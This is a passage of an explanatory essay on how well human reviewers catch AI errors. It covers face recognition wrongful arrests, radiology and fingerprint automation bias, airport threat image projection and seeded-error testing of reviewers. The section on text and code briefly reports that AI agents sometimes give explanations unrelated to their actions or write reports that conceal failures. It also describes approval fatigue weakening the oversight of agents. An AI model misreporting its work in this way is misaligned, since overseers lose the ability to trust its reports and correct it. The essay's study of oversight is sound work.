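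The technology has improved a great deal since the trials. In its annual report for the year to September 2025, the Metropolitan Police counted ten false alerts among more than three million scanned faces, and 962 arrests. If each arrest followed a correct alert, false alerts made up at most about 1% of all alerts, compared with at least a third in the trials. A better algorithm and a stricter threshold probably explain most of the change. Ten false alerts are too few to show how well officers catch them. Officers who see about a hundred correct alerts for every false one may have become more inclined to believe the next one.

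Use of the technology is still growing. Ojo reports that the force has used it 231 times in a year to scan around four million faces.

### Can a review requirement make things worse?

Ben Green, a researcher on technology and public policy, argues that such requirements can do harm. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), he examined 41 policies that call for people to oversee government algorithms. The policies mostly assume people can do the job, although research suggests that people cannot reliably spot an algorithm's errors or decide when to overrule it. This gives a false sense of security. An agency can justify adopting a flawed or controversial system by saying that a person will check it, and can blame that person when something goes wrong.

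New York's police responded to the Trevis Williams case in much this way. A spokesman said that the department never made an arrest based on face recognition alone, that the victim's identification had provided the evidence, and that it was "factually inaccurate" to say the technology had caused false arrests. The department could cite the human check, even though it had failed, to deny that the match was to blame.

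Green proposes that before an agency uses an algorithm, it should have to show that the algorithm is suitable for the decision and produce evidence that the planned human oversight works. The public or its representatives would then have to approve the plan. Article 14 requires suppliers to make oversight possible, but it doesn't require anyone to measure whether that oversight catches errors.

In a submission to the US government, the ACLU (2024) went further than Green, arguing that human review often makes face recognition less reliable. The Robert Williams case gives this some support, since the software returned hundreds of faces and the examiner narrowed them to one. But no study has compared real police searches with and without review, and officers in London dismissed some of the matches they saw.

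One reason to keep a reviewer who adds little accuracy at comparing faces is that she can use facts that are not in the pictures. Trevis Williams was eight inches taller than the man the victim had described, and Woodruff was visibly pregnant. In Nijeer Parks's case in New Jersey, DNA and fingerprints from the scene pointed to someone else. A detective who was poor at comparing faces could still have cleared all three. The Post found that in every wrongful arrest it knew of, police had not independently connected the person to the crime. These failures therefore support giving reviewers a different task rather than removing them.

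A reviewer may also have to answer for a decision. The detective in Gatlin's case had to explain himself under oath, and the one in Osorio's may have to pay damages, because the judge refused him immunity at this stage. Green worries that responsibility will fall on reviewers instead of on the agency that bought the system. How fair this is depends on what the reviewer could have done. It is reasonable to blame a detective for not checking an alibi, but less reasonable to blame him for failing to tell apart two men whom most people would confuse.

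Finally, review lets people contest a decision. EU data protection law generally entitles people to ask for a human to intervene when a computer alone has made a decision that seriously affects them. Someone who appeals can supply new evidence, such as a work schedule or a phone record, so the person hearing the appeal may correct errors that comparing faces would not reveal. But people can challenge a match only if they know about it. The police complaint against Gatlin said only that he "has been identified". Detroit's investigators must now attach the face recognition report to any warrant request against the person it names, and police and prosecutors must tell the defence that they used the technology.

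## Does the same pattern appear in other work?

Radiologists who check an AI's reading of a scan have trained for years, and programmers who check an AI's code can run it, so both seem better placed than an officer comparing two photographs of a stranger. In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) pooled 106 experiments covering many kinds of work, published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each experiment measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person saw the AI's input and then made the final decision, as in sequential review.

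The experiments measured success in different ways, so the researchers converted every result to Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the scores. By convention, 0.2 is a small difference and 0.5 a medium one. People with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI.

When people were better than the AI, combining the two gave better results than either alone, by 0.46. When the AI was better, adding a person made the results worse than the AI's own, by 0.54. In nearly all the face experiments, the AI was better than the people.

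One set of experiments in the review shows the difference especially clearly because the AI's accuracy, the screen layout and the source of participants were the same for each task.

| Task | AI alone | People alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 73% | 55% | 69% |
| Identifying birds in photographs | 73% | 81% | 90% |

The break-even rule sets the same limit for both tasks because the AI had the same error rate on both. To reach 90% on the birds, people must have corrected at least 63% of the AI's wrong answers. On the hotel reviews, where they were barely better than guessing, they must have overturned at least 5% of the AI's correct answers, and more if they corrected any of its errors. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at deciding when to trust the AI. They did not test this explanation, but it fits the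 face experiments, where people could recognise a bad system only on pairs they could judge fairly well themselves.

The results varied so much between experiments that the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace. *Confirmation bias* (2025), a paper on human supervision of AI, also notes that the overall loss disappeared when the analysis covered only studies from 2022 and 2023. The problem may therefore have been fading as AI and the ways of using it improved.

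A newer synthesis suggests that the same pattern holds for generative AI, the kind that writes text or makes images. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, covered 420 papers, almost none of them in the earlier set. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53, and again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone, by 0.35. The second figure comes from only 54 experiments, because most studies never tested the AI by itself. Without the outliers, the shortfall was 0.20.

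AI agents did nearly all the searching, reading and data extraction for this synthesis, so its reliability also depends on review. The researchers checked 30 papers at each stage, which they describe as a sanity check. An AI model from another company found no wrong figures in its own sample of 30 papers. That is reassuring, but errors could still be present in as many as one paper in ten.

The kind of task also matters. In the 2024 review, the loss appeared when people chose between fixed options, as a reviewer does when she accepts or overturns a decision. When people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though this gain could be due to chance. A person who writes worse reports than the AI may still improve one paragraph of the AI's report and leave the rest unchanged.

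### Radiologists and wrong suggestions

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether expertise protects reviewers from a machine's mistakes. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms and assigned each a category on BI-RADS, the standard scale for how suspicious a breast image looks. A supposed AI system suggested a category for each image. Its first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the radiologists reason to trust it, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

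The last column of the table is a rough calculation of each group's accuracy on those 40 images. The system itself was right on 70% of them.

| Radiologists | Correct when the AI was right | Correct when the AI was wrong | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% | 62% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% | 64% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% | 71% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists misjudged more than half of the images when the system's suggestion was wrong. Their final answers were about as accurate as the system's, and those of the other two groups were less accurate. The figures compare accuracy after right and wrong suggestions, without a baseline of accuracy with no suggestion, so part of each gap probably exists because right suggestions made people more accurate.

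*Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, notes that the system was simulated and had a high error rate. A more accurate system would make fewer errors for radiologists to miss, but it would also give them more correct answers to overturn. If the system had been right 95% of the time and the very experienced group had behaved the same way, they would have been right about 80% of the time. However, they would probably have trusted a more accurate system more and behaved differently.

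In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, very experienced readers resisted an AI's mistakes much better than inexperienced readers did. An aneurysm is a bulge in an artery that can burst. Nine readers examined 20 brain scans twice, once with the AI's findings marked and once without. Of the scans where the AI had marked an aneurysm that did not exist, inexperienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable without the AI's findings but only 23% with them. Very experienced readers rated 63% as unremarkable both times.

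Without the AI, the two groups had cleared these scans equally often, but only the experienced readers kept doing so when the AI marked false findings. They were probably able to because of the kind of error the AI made. Some of its false findings were harmless variations in the arteries, such as a small funnel-shaped widening where one artery branches off another. A reader who has seen many of these can explain what the AI marked without assuming an aneurysm. An officer looking at two similar strangers has no such knowledge. The evidence is thin, though, since each group's percentages come from just 30 readings.

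### When the AI diagnoses better than the doctor

In both studies, the reviewers were specialists in the images they were reading. A general physician reviewing an AI's diagnosis of a rare disease would be in a weaker position. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of an AI tool that diagnoses patients step by step, as doctors do. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the tool was more than twice as accurate as general physicians on complex cases.

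The Korean news report *Better Than a Doctor* (Park, 2026) describes how researchers used 304 very difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The AI was right on 83% of them. Physicians were right on 22% without reference materials and 36% when they could use textbooks and search the internet. On cases from American emergency departments, the AI was right on 80% and physicians on 47%.

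The comparison put the doctors at a disadvantage. Park relays the technology site TechCrunch's objection that they were internists and general practitioners, whereas a hospital would give cases like these to specialists or a team. Still, many patients see a generalist first, and a hospital may ask that generalist to approve the AI's diagnosis.

These results are for the AI and the doctors working separately, so they do not show what review would add. If a generalist with textbooks reviewed the AI's diagnoses, she might correct 36% of the wrong ones, the same share of cases that she solves without the AI. By the break-even rule, she could then overturn at most about 7% of the correct ones before her review did more harm than good. She would probably correct fewer than 36%, because cases the AI gets wrong are likely to be difficult for her too. But she may recognise the right diagnosis when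 she sees it, even if she would never have thought of it herself.

In medicine, as in face matching, combining separate judgements by a rule looks more promising than giving a person the final decision. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes an analysis of more than 40,000 diagnoses that people and AI models made for over 2,100 written case descriptions. Groups that included both people and AI were more accurate than groups of only one kind, because people and AI tended to make different errors. Adding one AI model to a group of people improved accuracy, as did adding a person to a group of models.

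In diagnosis, agreement between two judges is a much better sign that they are right than it is in face matching, because there are hundreds of possible diseases and judges who make unrelated mistakes will usually name different ones. Face matching has only two possible answers, so two judges who are both wrong always agree.

### Fingerprint examiners

Fingerprint examiners do work much like reviewing a face recognition search. A computer returns a candidate list of prints similar to one from a crime scene, and the examiner checks the list. Dror and Wertheim (2011), in *Quantified Assessment of AFIS Contextual Information on Accuracy and Reliability*, slipped thousands of altered lists into the normal work of 23 examiners. When a list contained the matching print, the researchers placed it at or near the top or the bottom.

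Examiners were more likely to choose a wrong print if it was at the top of the list, even when the right one was further down. The matching print's position affected them more when they spent less time on the comparison, while its similarity score had no effect. Hiding the scores would therefore not have removed the computer's influence, because examiners could still see from the order of the list which prints the computer had ranked as most similar.

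The best-known fingerprint error began with such a list. In March 2004 terrorists bombed several commuter trains in Madrid, killing almost 200 people. Spanish police found a fingerprint on a bag of detonators and sent an image of it to the FBI. According to the *Chronology of Events Related to the Mayfield Case*, by the US Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General, the FBI's system searched databases holding the prints of more than 47 million people. An examiner decided that the fourth print on one list of 20 matched and stopped comparing the others on that list. The fourth print belonged to Brandon Mayfield, a lawyer in Oregon.

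A second examiner, with 35 years of experience, confirmed the match, and the head of the unit agreed. Two colleagues who looked at the prints informally noticed differences, but neither had time for a full comparison. In April the Spanish police told the FBI that they had compared the prints and did not think they matched. FBI examiners replied that they were "absolutely confident". The FBI arrested Mayfield in May, and a court-appointed independent expert also concluded that the print was his. The Spanish police had by then matched it to an Algerian man, Ouhnane Daoud. All four experts who had attributed the print to Mayfield were wrong, and he went home after two weeks in custody.

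Daoud's prints were not in the American database, so every print on the lists belonged to someone else. Ten features of the print from the bag were consistent with both men's fingers. The Office of the Inspector General concluded that the size of the database and the power of the search had produced an unusually close non-match. White and colleagues blamed the same problem for some of the errors in their passport experiment.

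The investigators also found that the examiners had reasoned in a circle. Once they had seen ten similar features, they began to find others in the blurred print that were not there, because they were using Mayfield's clear print as a guide to where to look. They also found an explanation for each difference. When the whole upper left part of the print did not match, for example, they decided that it came from a separate touch, perhaps by another person. Each explanation was plausible, but together they required too many coincidences.

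Some outside experts blamed too much faith in the search system. The investigators disagreed, because the system had produced a list of candidates rather than a single answer, and the first examiner had searched for at least seven other prints from the case without declaring a match. He did not simply follow the system, but one of its candidates was exceptionally deceptive, and the people who checked his work knew what he had concluded. The investigators could not establish whether this knowledge swayed the second examiner. The court's expert made the same mistake although he had no FBI colleagues to please, and the investigators gave this some weight, but he too was checking a match that others had already declared.

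Knowledge of a case can change an examiner's mind. *Does contextual information affect expert opinions* describes an experiment in which the psychologist Itiel Dror asked five fingerprint experts to look at prints that supposedly came from the mistaken Mayfield identification. Four of them changed identifications they had made earlier. Five people are too few to show how common this is, but they were working in their normal surroundings and did not know they were being tested.

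### When experts do catch close non-matches

After the Mayfield case, the FBI Laboratory commissioned research on how accurate fingerprint examiners are. The results are the best evidence that people can review a computer's closest candidates well. According to the Office of the Inspector General's *A Review of the FBI’s Progress in Responding to the Recommendations* (2011), the researchers chose prints comparable to those from a search of more than 58 million people. Examiners were right 99.8% of the time when they declared a match and 85% of the time when they ruled one out. Other examiners who independently judged the same prints caught every false match and most of the wrong exclusions.

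These examiners had several advantages over face reviewers. A good fingerprint contains many small features, such as places where a ridge ends or splits, and an examiner can follow the ridges one at a time and record what she finds. If a print is too unclear, she can refuse to compare it or call the result inconclusive, whereas a border officer must decide about everyone in the queue. By 2011, new FBI examiners also spent six months in the classroom and another year working under supervision, while a border officer has a one-day course, if any.

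The second judgements were also independent, unlike those in the Mayfield case. An independent check might still not have saved Mayfield, because his print was so close to the real one that it could have fooled a second examiner too. The examiners' caution also has a drawback, because about one in seven of their exclusions was wrong. In a real investigation, some of those errors would lead the police to stop looking at guilty people.

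### Text, code and requests for approval

Reviewing a language model's output is different again, because the reviewer may have to judge pages of text with no single right answer. People can also find it hard to tell when a task is beyond the model's abilities. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) summarises a 2023 experiment in which consultants worked with or without AI. On tasks within the AI's abilities, consultants using it completed 12.2% more work and were 25.1% faster than those without it. On a task just outside its abilities, they were correct less often, by 19 percentage points. Today's models are far more capable and may now be able to handle that task, but users still have to notice when a new task is too hard for the model.

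Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, cite studies in which people treated a fluent style, or the mere presence of citations, as a sign that an answer was accurate. Neither is good evidence of accuracy, because a model can write a false sentence as smoothly as a true one, and a citation helps only if the reader opens it and finds that it supports the claim.

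Experienced programmers take shortcuts too. Mitchell and colleagues describe research on developers who supervise coding agents, AI systems that write and change software in many steps with little help. The developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a reliable account of what it would do. They also assumed that code was correct if it passed its unit tests, short programs that check whether code gives the expected result for particular inputs. A function that calculates train fares might pass its tests for adults and children but still charge the wrong fare to anyone born on 29 February.

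Many agents also ask for permission before certain actions, such as deleting a file or running a command. Users see so many of these requests that they stop reading them closely, which researchers call approval fatigue. Nearly all the requests are harmless, just as nearly everyone in a passport queue is honest. Suppose a user answers 200 requests a day and one in 1,000 is harmful. In a five-day week, she will see about one harmful request and 999 harmless ones.

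She is also worse placed than a border officer in one respect, because each time she refuses the agent she delays her own work, while the officer has no personal interest in whether a traveller gets through.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that long use of AI makes this worse, because people who hand over a task get less practice at it and gradually lose the skill they need to supervise it. This is plausible, but their paper is a position paper, and much of the evidence it cites on fatigue comes from users' own accounts. It gives no catch rate for harmful requests, so it can't be used to compare people who approve agents' actions with people who match faces.

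Two other studies from 2026 do measure human judgement. For *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton collected 92 pairs of proposals for AI safety research and asked which proposal in each pair was better. They estimated that people would agree with the experts' labels 77% of the time, while the best AI model they tested agreed 60% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. People were ahead of AI on this task, as they were at identifying the birds, so a person who reviews a model's choice of proposals may well improve it. But the labels are opinions, so a reviewer who disagrees with one may be wrong or may have seen something the experts missed, and it could take years of research to find out which.

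In *TheoPhysEval*, Chandra and colleagues gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations from theoretical physics, most of which would take a leading expert up to about a day. It got 49 right. Several of its answers first counted as wrong because they differed from the human solutions, but those solutions turned out to contain errors. A reviewer who trusted them would have overturned several correct answers and at most one wrong one.

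Researchers can calculate a reviewer's catch rate only if they know which of the AI's answers are wrong, as they do with faces. When an AI works at the limit of what experts can do, the answer key may contain as many errors as the AI's answers, so a reviewer who correctly accepts an answer may appear to have missed a mistake.

### Reasons, tests and answers that are easy to check

When the model and human solutions to the physics calculations disagreed, a physicist could go through both line by line and find the mistake. Two officers who disagree about a pair of faces can point to an ear or a jaw, but neither can prove the other wrong from the pictures.

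Written reasons are useful only if the reviewer can check them. In a calculation, a reviewer can check that each line follows from the one before without knowing how the model really arrived at its answer. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is harder to rely on. Mitchell and colleagues cite evidence that agents sometimes give reasons that had little to do with what they did, or write reports that conceal failures. A user who asks why an agent deleted a file would need the record of its actions to know whether its explanation is true.

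This may be why research on explanations has given mixed results. The 2024 review found that explanations made no significant difference to how well people and AI performed together. In the 2026 synthesis, people improved more over working alone when the AI gave explanations, but the researchers warn that the experiments with explanations may have differed from the others in other ways. The Mayfield case shows that people can also produce convincing reasons for a wrong answer.

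Testing a program can reveal an error that a reviewer could not have found by reading the code. If a program meant to sort names alphabetically puts Baker before Adams, anyone can see that it is wrong. A reviewer who overturns the AI's work only when she can demonstrate a fault has a wrongful override rate close to zero, so under the break-even rule even a low catch rate makes the work more accurate. An officer comparing faces has no such test unless she looks beyond the pictures, as Trevis Williams's lawyers did with his phone's location.

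Tests reveal only the faults that somebody thought to test for. The developers assumed that code was correct if it passed, when the tests had shown only that it gave the right results for a few inputs.

Some answers are also much easier to check than to find. A computer may need weeks to split a very long number into its two prime factors, but anyone with a calculator program can multiply the factors and see whether they give the original number. Similarly, a doctor who would never have thought of a rare disease may be able to confirm it with a blood test. In such cases, a reviewer can be far less capable than the AI and still catch most of its errors.

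The advantage shrinks when there is a lot to check. If an AI writes a report with 200 factual claims and each takes three minutes to look up, a full review takes ten hours. A busy reader will check a few claims and judge the rest by how convincing they sound.

Other work cannot be checked quickly. A manager deciding whether an AI's research proposal is promising cannot check it without doing the research, so she has to rely on her impression, much as the border officer does. She also has less chance of learning how accurate her impressions are, because nobody can test her on proposals with known right answers.

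## How can an organisation test and improve its human review?

An agency that checks faces can test its reviewers on cases with known answers, but the usual standards don't require it to. Edakoth and colleagues point out that the international standards for testing biometric systems cover the algorithm's accuracy but not the people who review its matches.

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework for human oversight that draws on computer science, psychology, philosophy and law. Under this framework, oversight is effective if it makes harm less likely or less severe. By that standard, an agency that lets an officer override the AI still has to find out whether the officer's decisions reduce harm.

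### Test reviewers on the algorithm's own false matches

The agency should start by measuring how well its reviewers spot false matches when they cannot see the algorithm's answer. It should test them on pairs of faces that its own algorithm wrongly matches at the threshold the agency uses, because a general test may be too easy. People score a d′ of about 1.7 on the short versions of the updated Glasgow test, while Edakoth and colleagues' volunteers scored 1.24 on the hardest false matches. A reviewer with no bias towards answering "match" or "non-match" would miss about 20% of impostors at a d′ of 1.7 and about 27% at 1.24.

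The agency can find such pairs by running the algorithm on photographs of people whose identities it knows, comparing everyone with everyone else. Edakoth and colleagues had photographs of 2,087 people, which make about 2.2 million pairs. At a false match rate of one in a million, an algorithm would wrongly match about two of those pairs. With photographs of 22,000 people, it would wrongly match about 240. Someone has to check these matches by other means, since two records that look like a false match may belong to one person who applied under two names.

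The test should also include ordinary genuine pairs, to show how many honest people the reviewers would turn away. If the agency changes its algorithm or threshold, it needs a new test, because the false matches will be different.

### Put seeded errors into normal work

A reviewer may look harder when she knows she is being tested. To measure her catch rate (r) in normal conditions, the agency can add seeded errors (cases where it knows the AI's answer is wrong) to her workload. The software records her decision and removes the case before it affects anyone.

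The number of seeded errors the agency needs depends on how precise the estimate has to be. For 95% confidence and a margin of error m, it is

n = 1.96² × r(1 − r) / m²

If the catch rate is near 80% and the agency wants to know it to within 5 percentage points, it needs about 246 seeded errors (3.84 × 0.16 / 0.0025). With 100 seeded errors the margin of error is 8 points, and with 25 it is 16.

If 2% of cases are seeded errors, a reviewer has to check 12,300 cases to see 246 seeded errors. At the 60 lists a day that the Australian passport staff handled, that would take one person 205 working days. Ten reviewers could do it in a month, but the result would apply only to the team as a whole, because each reviewer would have seen only about 25 seeded errors. The agency should also use 246 different pairs of faces, because repeating a few pairs would mainly measure how hard those pairs are.

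The agency also needs the wrongful override rate (w). It can add correct matches of people whose identities it knows, or check each overturned decision against other evidence, such as fingerprints. Measuring a rate near 1% to within half a percentage point takes about 1,500 correct cases.

The software already records how often reviewers overturn the AI, but this rate doesn't show how well they review because it mixes good overrides with bad ones. It equals e·r + (1 − e)·w, where e is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong, r is the share of wrong decisions that reviewers overturn, and w is the share of correct decisions that they overturn. Suppose ten of 10,000 decisions are wrong and a reviewer overturns eight. She may have caught eight of the ten errors, or missed all ten and overturned eight correct decisions. A reviewer who overturns nothing may be working with an algorithm that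 made no errors, or may be clicking "accept" without looking.

Seeded errors also have to resemble the AI's own. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), an article about AI systems that write and test software, proposes checking this by dividing a checker's miss rate on the AI's own errors by the miss rate on errors that someone seeded independently. A ratio of 1 means the checker and the AI fail independently. If officers miss 10% of look-alikes picked by a colleague but 25% of the algorithm's own false matches, the ratio is 2.5, and a test that used only the colleague's pairs would greatly overstate how well officers protect against the algorithm's errors.

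### How airports use false threat images

Airports have long used a technology called threat image projection to plant false threats in baggage screening. The X-ray machine adds a stored picture of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag. When a screener reports a threat, the system immediately shows her whether it had added one. If it had, she examines the bag again without the false image, and if it had not, staff inspect the bag further. EU rules require extra training for screeners who find too few of the false threats.

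Buser, Schwaninger and colleagues (2025), in *Reliability and validity of threat image projection data*, analysed 1.2 million of these images, shown to 728 screeners at a European airport over four years. The system added them to 2.9% of bags. To find out whether screeners' scores on the images reflected real ability, the researchers compared them with the results of 1,184 covert tests, in which people recruited by the airport tried to get real prohibited items past the screeners. Screeners who scored one standard deviation higher on the false images had almost 50% higher odds of finding the real item.

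The scores therefore help distinguish better screeners from worse ones, but they overstate how many real threats screeners find. Screeners caught 79% of the items in the covert tests and a larger share of the false images.

A manager also needs a lot of data to judge one person. With about 100 images per screener, the scores had a reliability of 0.7, so 70% of the variation between screeners reflected real differences and the rest was chance. The recommended minimum for a score that affects someone's job is 0.8, and reaching that took between 159 and 324 images, depending on the half-year. The number of images needed rose because average scores climbed above 90%, which made good screeners harder to tell apart. The screeners may have become more skilled, or they may have learned to recognise the images, since each of the airport's two libraries held only about 1,000.

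Some false images are also easy to recognise as false. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 screeners rated 600 of them. About a third looked artificial or showed something implausible, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. These flaws affected 65% of images with the item among loose belongings in a tray, but 8% of those with the item in a bag. Screeners who learn to look for such flaws will score well without getting better at finding weapons. A face matching agency could make the same mistake if its seeded photographs had a different crop or background from the real ones.

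The airport's system also did not measure false alarms, so a screener who stopped every bag would have had a perfect score. Staff reject many bags for good reasons, such as a large bottle of water, and the system did not separate these rejections from mistakes.

GAO's *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report from the US government's audit office, found that nearly 14% of American airports had sent headquarters no results from false threat images in 2013. Some had switched the images off for long periods because the software did not work with new X-ray machines. In a separate programme of covert tests at 40 airports, screeners did worse when an outside contractor ran the tests than when local staff did. Officials suspected that the local tests had not stayed secret, and several airports had trouble finding testers the screeners would not recognise.

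Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight, in which a person checks individual decisions, from systemic oversight, in which someone follows the results over time and changes the system, the staffing or the task. The American airports collected data that could have supported systemic oversight, but headquarters did not analyse it for national trends. An agency that plants errors to test its reviewers should put a named person in charge of acting on the results, preferably someone who does not manage the reviewers.

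### Do seeded errors flatter the catch rate?

The main objection to seeding is that it makes errors more common, and people catch a larger share of errors when they expect them. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications on visual search, the task of finding a target among other objects. When targets were rare, people became much less willing to report one (Hedges' g = 1.80), but their ability to tell whether one was present did not reliably change. Smaller studies found larger shifts in willingness, so the true average shift may be smaller.

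Seeding could considerably increase the number of errors a reviewer sees. If 0.1% of an algorithm's decisions are wrong and the agency seeds errors into another 2%, about 20 of every 21 errors the reviewer sees will be seeded.

But if she cannot tell seeded errors from real ones, she should catch real errors of the same difficulty just as often while the seeding continues. The catch rate becomes misleading when an agency seeds errors for a month, reports the result and then stops. It is better to seed at a low, steady rate all year. Reviewers may then overturn more correct decisions too, so the agency should measure w over the same period.

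Seeding is less promising as a way to make reviewers more skilled. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, compared it with using a second reader. Either two people searched each image for a simulated tumour, or one person did and used the time saved to search extra images that all contained one, which raised the share of images with a tumour from 4% to 44%. In the more realistic of two experiments, people found more tumours with the extra images, but their false alarm rate almost tripled, to about 20%, and they were no better at telling images with a tumour from images without. The participants were mostly students, and only 14 did the initial searching. Chen and Howe nevertheless advised against a clinical trial.

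Immediate feedback on seeded errors creates another risk. Buser and colleagues warn that when the system reports that it has not inserted a threat, a screener may assume the bag is safe. An agency that reviews faces can avoid this by removing seeded cases without telling reviewers at the time and giving them their results later.

### Compare the AI, the reviewers and the two together

Gaube and colleagues describe three increasingly demanding goals for oversight. A person may only have to take over when the AI fails, or may also have to detect its errors. The third goal is for the person and the AI to do better together than either would alone. To find out whether its reviewers meet this third goal, the agency has to compare the reviewers alone, the algorithm alone, and the two together on the same cases. It can randomly assign some reviewers to judge the cases alone and others to judge them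 with the algorithm's answer on the screen.

The percentage of correct answers in such a test can be very misleading, because the test has to contain far more errors than real work does. A reviewer might catch 80% of the AI's errors and overturn 2% of its correct decisions. She would raise accuracy from 50% to 89% in a test where half of the AI's answers are wrong, but lower it from 99.9% to 98% at work, where 0.1% are wrong. The agency should therefore take r and w from the test and put them into the break-even rule with the AI's real error rate, adjusted for how harmful each kind of error is.

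To estimate the real error rate, an organisation needs an audit that does not rely on comparing faces. Even if auditors check 3,000 randomly chosen decisions and find no errors, they can be 95% confident only that the error rate is below about one in 1,000.

### Record the reviewer's judgement first

An agency can record a reviewer's rating before showing her the algorithm's answer. The rating shows how well she does unaided, and a fixed rule can combine it with the algorithm's score. If the agency lets her revise the rating and counts only the revised answer, it loses most of that benefit, because people in the time-pressure experiment often switched to the algorithm's wrong answer.

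Judging first also takes time, about 83 hours for 10,000 matches at 30 seconds a pair. If the agency only wants to monitor its reviewers, a random 5% of cases would be enough and would take about four hours. It could also ask for a first judgement only when the algorithm's score is close to the threshold. It would then need to mix in some clear cases, or reviewers will learn that every pair they judge first is doubtful.

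Showing reviewers a score instead of a verdict is cheaper, but before relying on this, an agency should insert known errors into their cases to check that it helps them catch false matches.

### Choose which cases people see

Checking everything can be a poor use of reviewers' time. In a study by Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, people with marking experience had 20 minutes to check an AI's grades for 82 student answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They were more positive about concentrating on borderline cases, or on the kinds of answer the AI tended to mark too generously. The researchers studied how people experienced the work, so these preferences do not show which approach catches the most errors.

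An agency can sensibly start by sending reviewers the cases with borderline scores, but it should also send them a random sample of the rest. Otherwise, they will never see the look-alikes that score far above the threshold.

Whether a match needs human review depends on the stakes as well as the score. Ghanem proposes five criteria for how freely an AI should act: how serious the consequences are, whether they are reversible, how urgent the decision is, how easy it is to verify, and whether an opponent is trying to fool the system. A match that could lead to an arrest should get a human check however high its score, because the harm from an arrest can't be fully undone. A gate that wrongly refuses a traveller does much less harm, since an officer at a desk can quickly correct the mistake.

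### Feedback, staff and working hours

Caruso and colleagues found that the shift towards missing rare targets was larger in studies that gave feedback after every decision than in studies that gave none. Summaries after a block of decisions had no reliable effect, although all the evidence on them came from one publication. During normal work, it is therefore probably safer to give reviewers a weekly summary of the errors they missed and the correct decisions they overturned. Feedback on each answer is better kept for training sessions, where mismatches can be common.

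Seeded errors can also help with staffing. Selecting people who are good at face matching has improved accuracy more than training courses have, and an agency that has seeded errors for a year will have some evidence of who is good at the actual job. It should test the best performers again before giving them the hardest cases, because some of them will have done well by luck.

Limits on how long reviewers work without a break have less support than one might expect. EU rules let airport screeners examine X-ray images for only 20 minutes at a time. In a laboratory experiment for Buser's doctoral thesis, *Measuring and Maintaining Performance in X-ray Baggage Inspection at Security Checkpoints* (2023), 71 screeners examined images for an hour, either without stopping or with a ten-minute break every 20 minutes. Detection did not decline in either group, but those without breaks reported more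 distress.

In a later four-month study at an airport, some screeners could work for up to an hour. They found fewer false threats the longer they worked, but only when they were examining many images per minute. Buser suggests that sessions of 30 to 40 minutes could be acceptable. These screeners could stop whenever they felt tired, so the result may not apply to people who can't. It still gives an agency that reviews faces a reason to limit the number of cases per minute as well as the length of a shift.

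### Add a second independent reader

The effect of a second reviewer depends on what happens when the two disagree. Suppose an algorithm makes 10,000 decisions, ten of them wrong, and each reviewer catches 80% of the errors and overturns 2% of the correct decisions. The table shows the average results if the two reviewers' mistakes are unrelated.

| Who can overturn the algorithm | Errors corrected | Correct decisions overturned |
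|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 8 | 200 |
| Either of two reviewers | 9.6 | 396 |
| Two reviewers, only if they agree | 6.4 | 4 |

Only the rule that requires agreement reduces total errors. Reviewers who follow it catch fewer of the algorithm's errors but avoid almost all wrongful overrides, which is a good trade-off when the algorithm is rarely wrong.

Real reviewers will not do this well, because the same pairs tend to confuse both. If the second reviewer rejected 30% of the genuine pairs that the first had rejected, the two would overturn about 60 correct decisions instead of four. In related research on visual search, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes seven attempts to stop people missing rare targets, in which having two people search together did not help. An agency can measure how far its reviewers' mistakes overlap by giving both the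 same seeded errors and genuine pairs without letting either see the other's answers.

### When to rely on something other than review

Before running the tests, the agency should decide what values of r and w it needs. Otherwise it may be tempted to accept whatever its reviewers achieve. If the reviewers still fall short after changes to their work, or if nobody can find enough known errors to test them, the agency should stop counting review as protection against false matches.

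One alternative is a stricter threshold, if it would stop as many impostors as the reviewers do while turning away fewer honest people.

A second algorithm can recheck every match quickly and does not get tired, but it helps only if its errors differ from the first one's. Buying it from another company doesn't guarantee that they will. Ghanem points out that different companies may have trained their AI models on the same data, and cites research in which models' errors became more alike as the models became more capable. That article concerns software, but an agency can check for shared errors in face matching by running the second algorithm on the first one's false matches.

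When a picture is poor, taking another may help more than studying it for longer. In NIST's tests, even the best algorithm missed far more genuine pairs when one of the photographs came from an unattended kiosk. An officer can ask a traveller to face the camera for a new picture, but police usually cannot retake a surveillance image. If it is too blurred, they may do better not to search with it.

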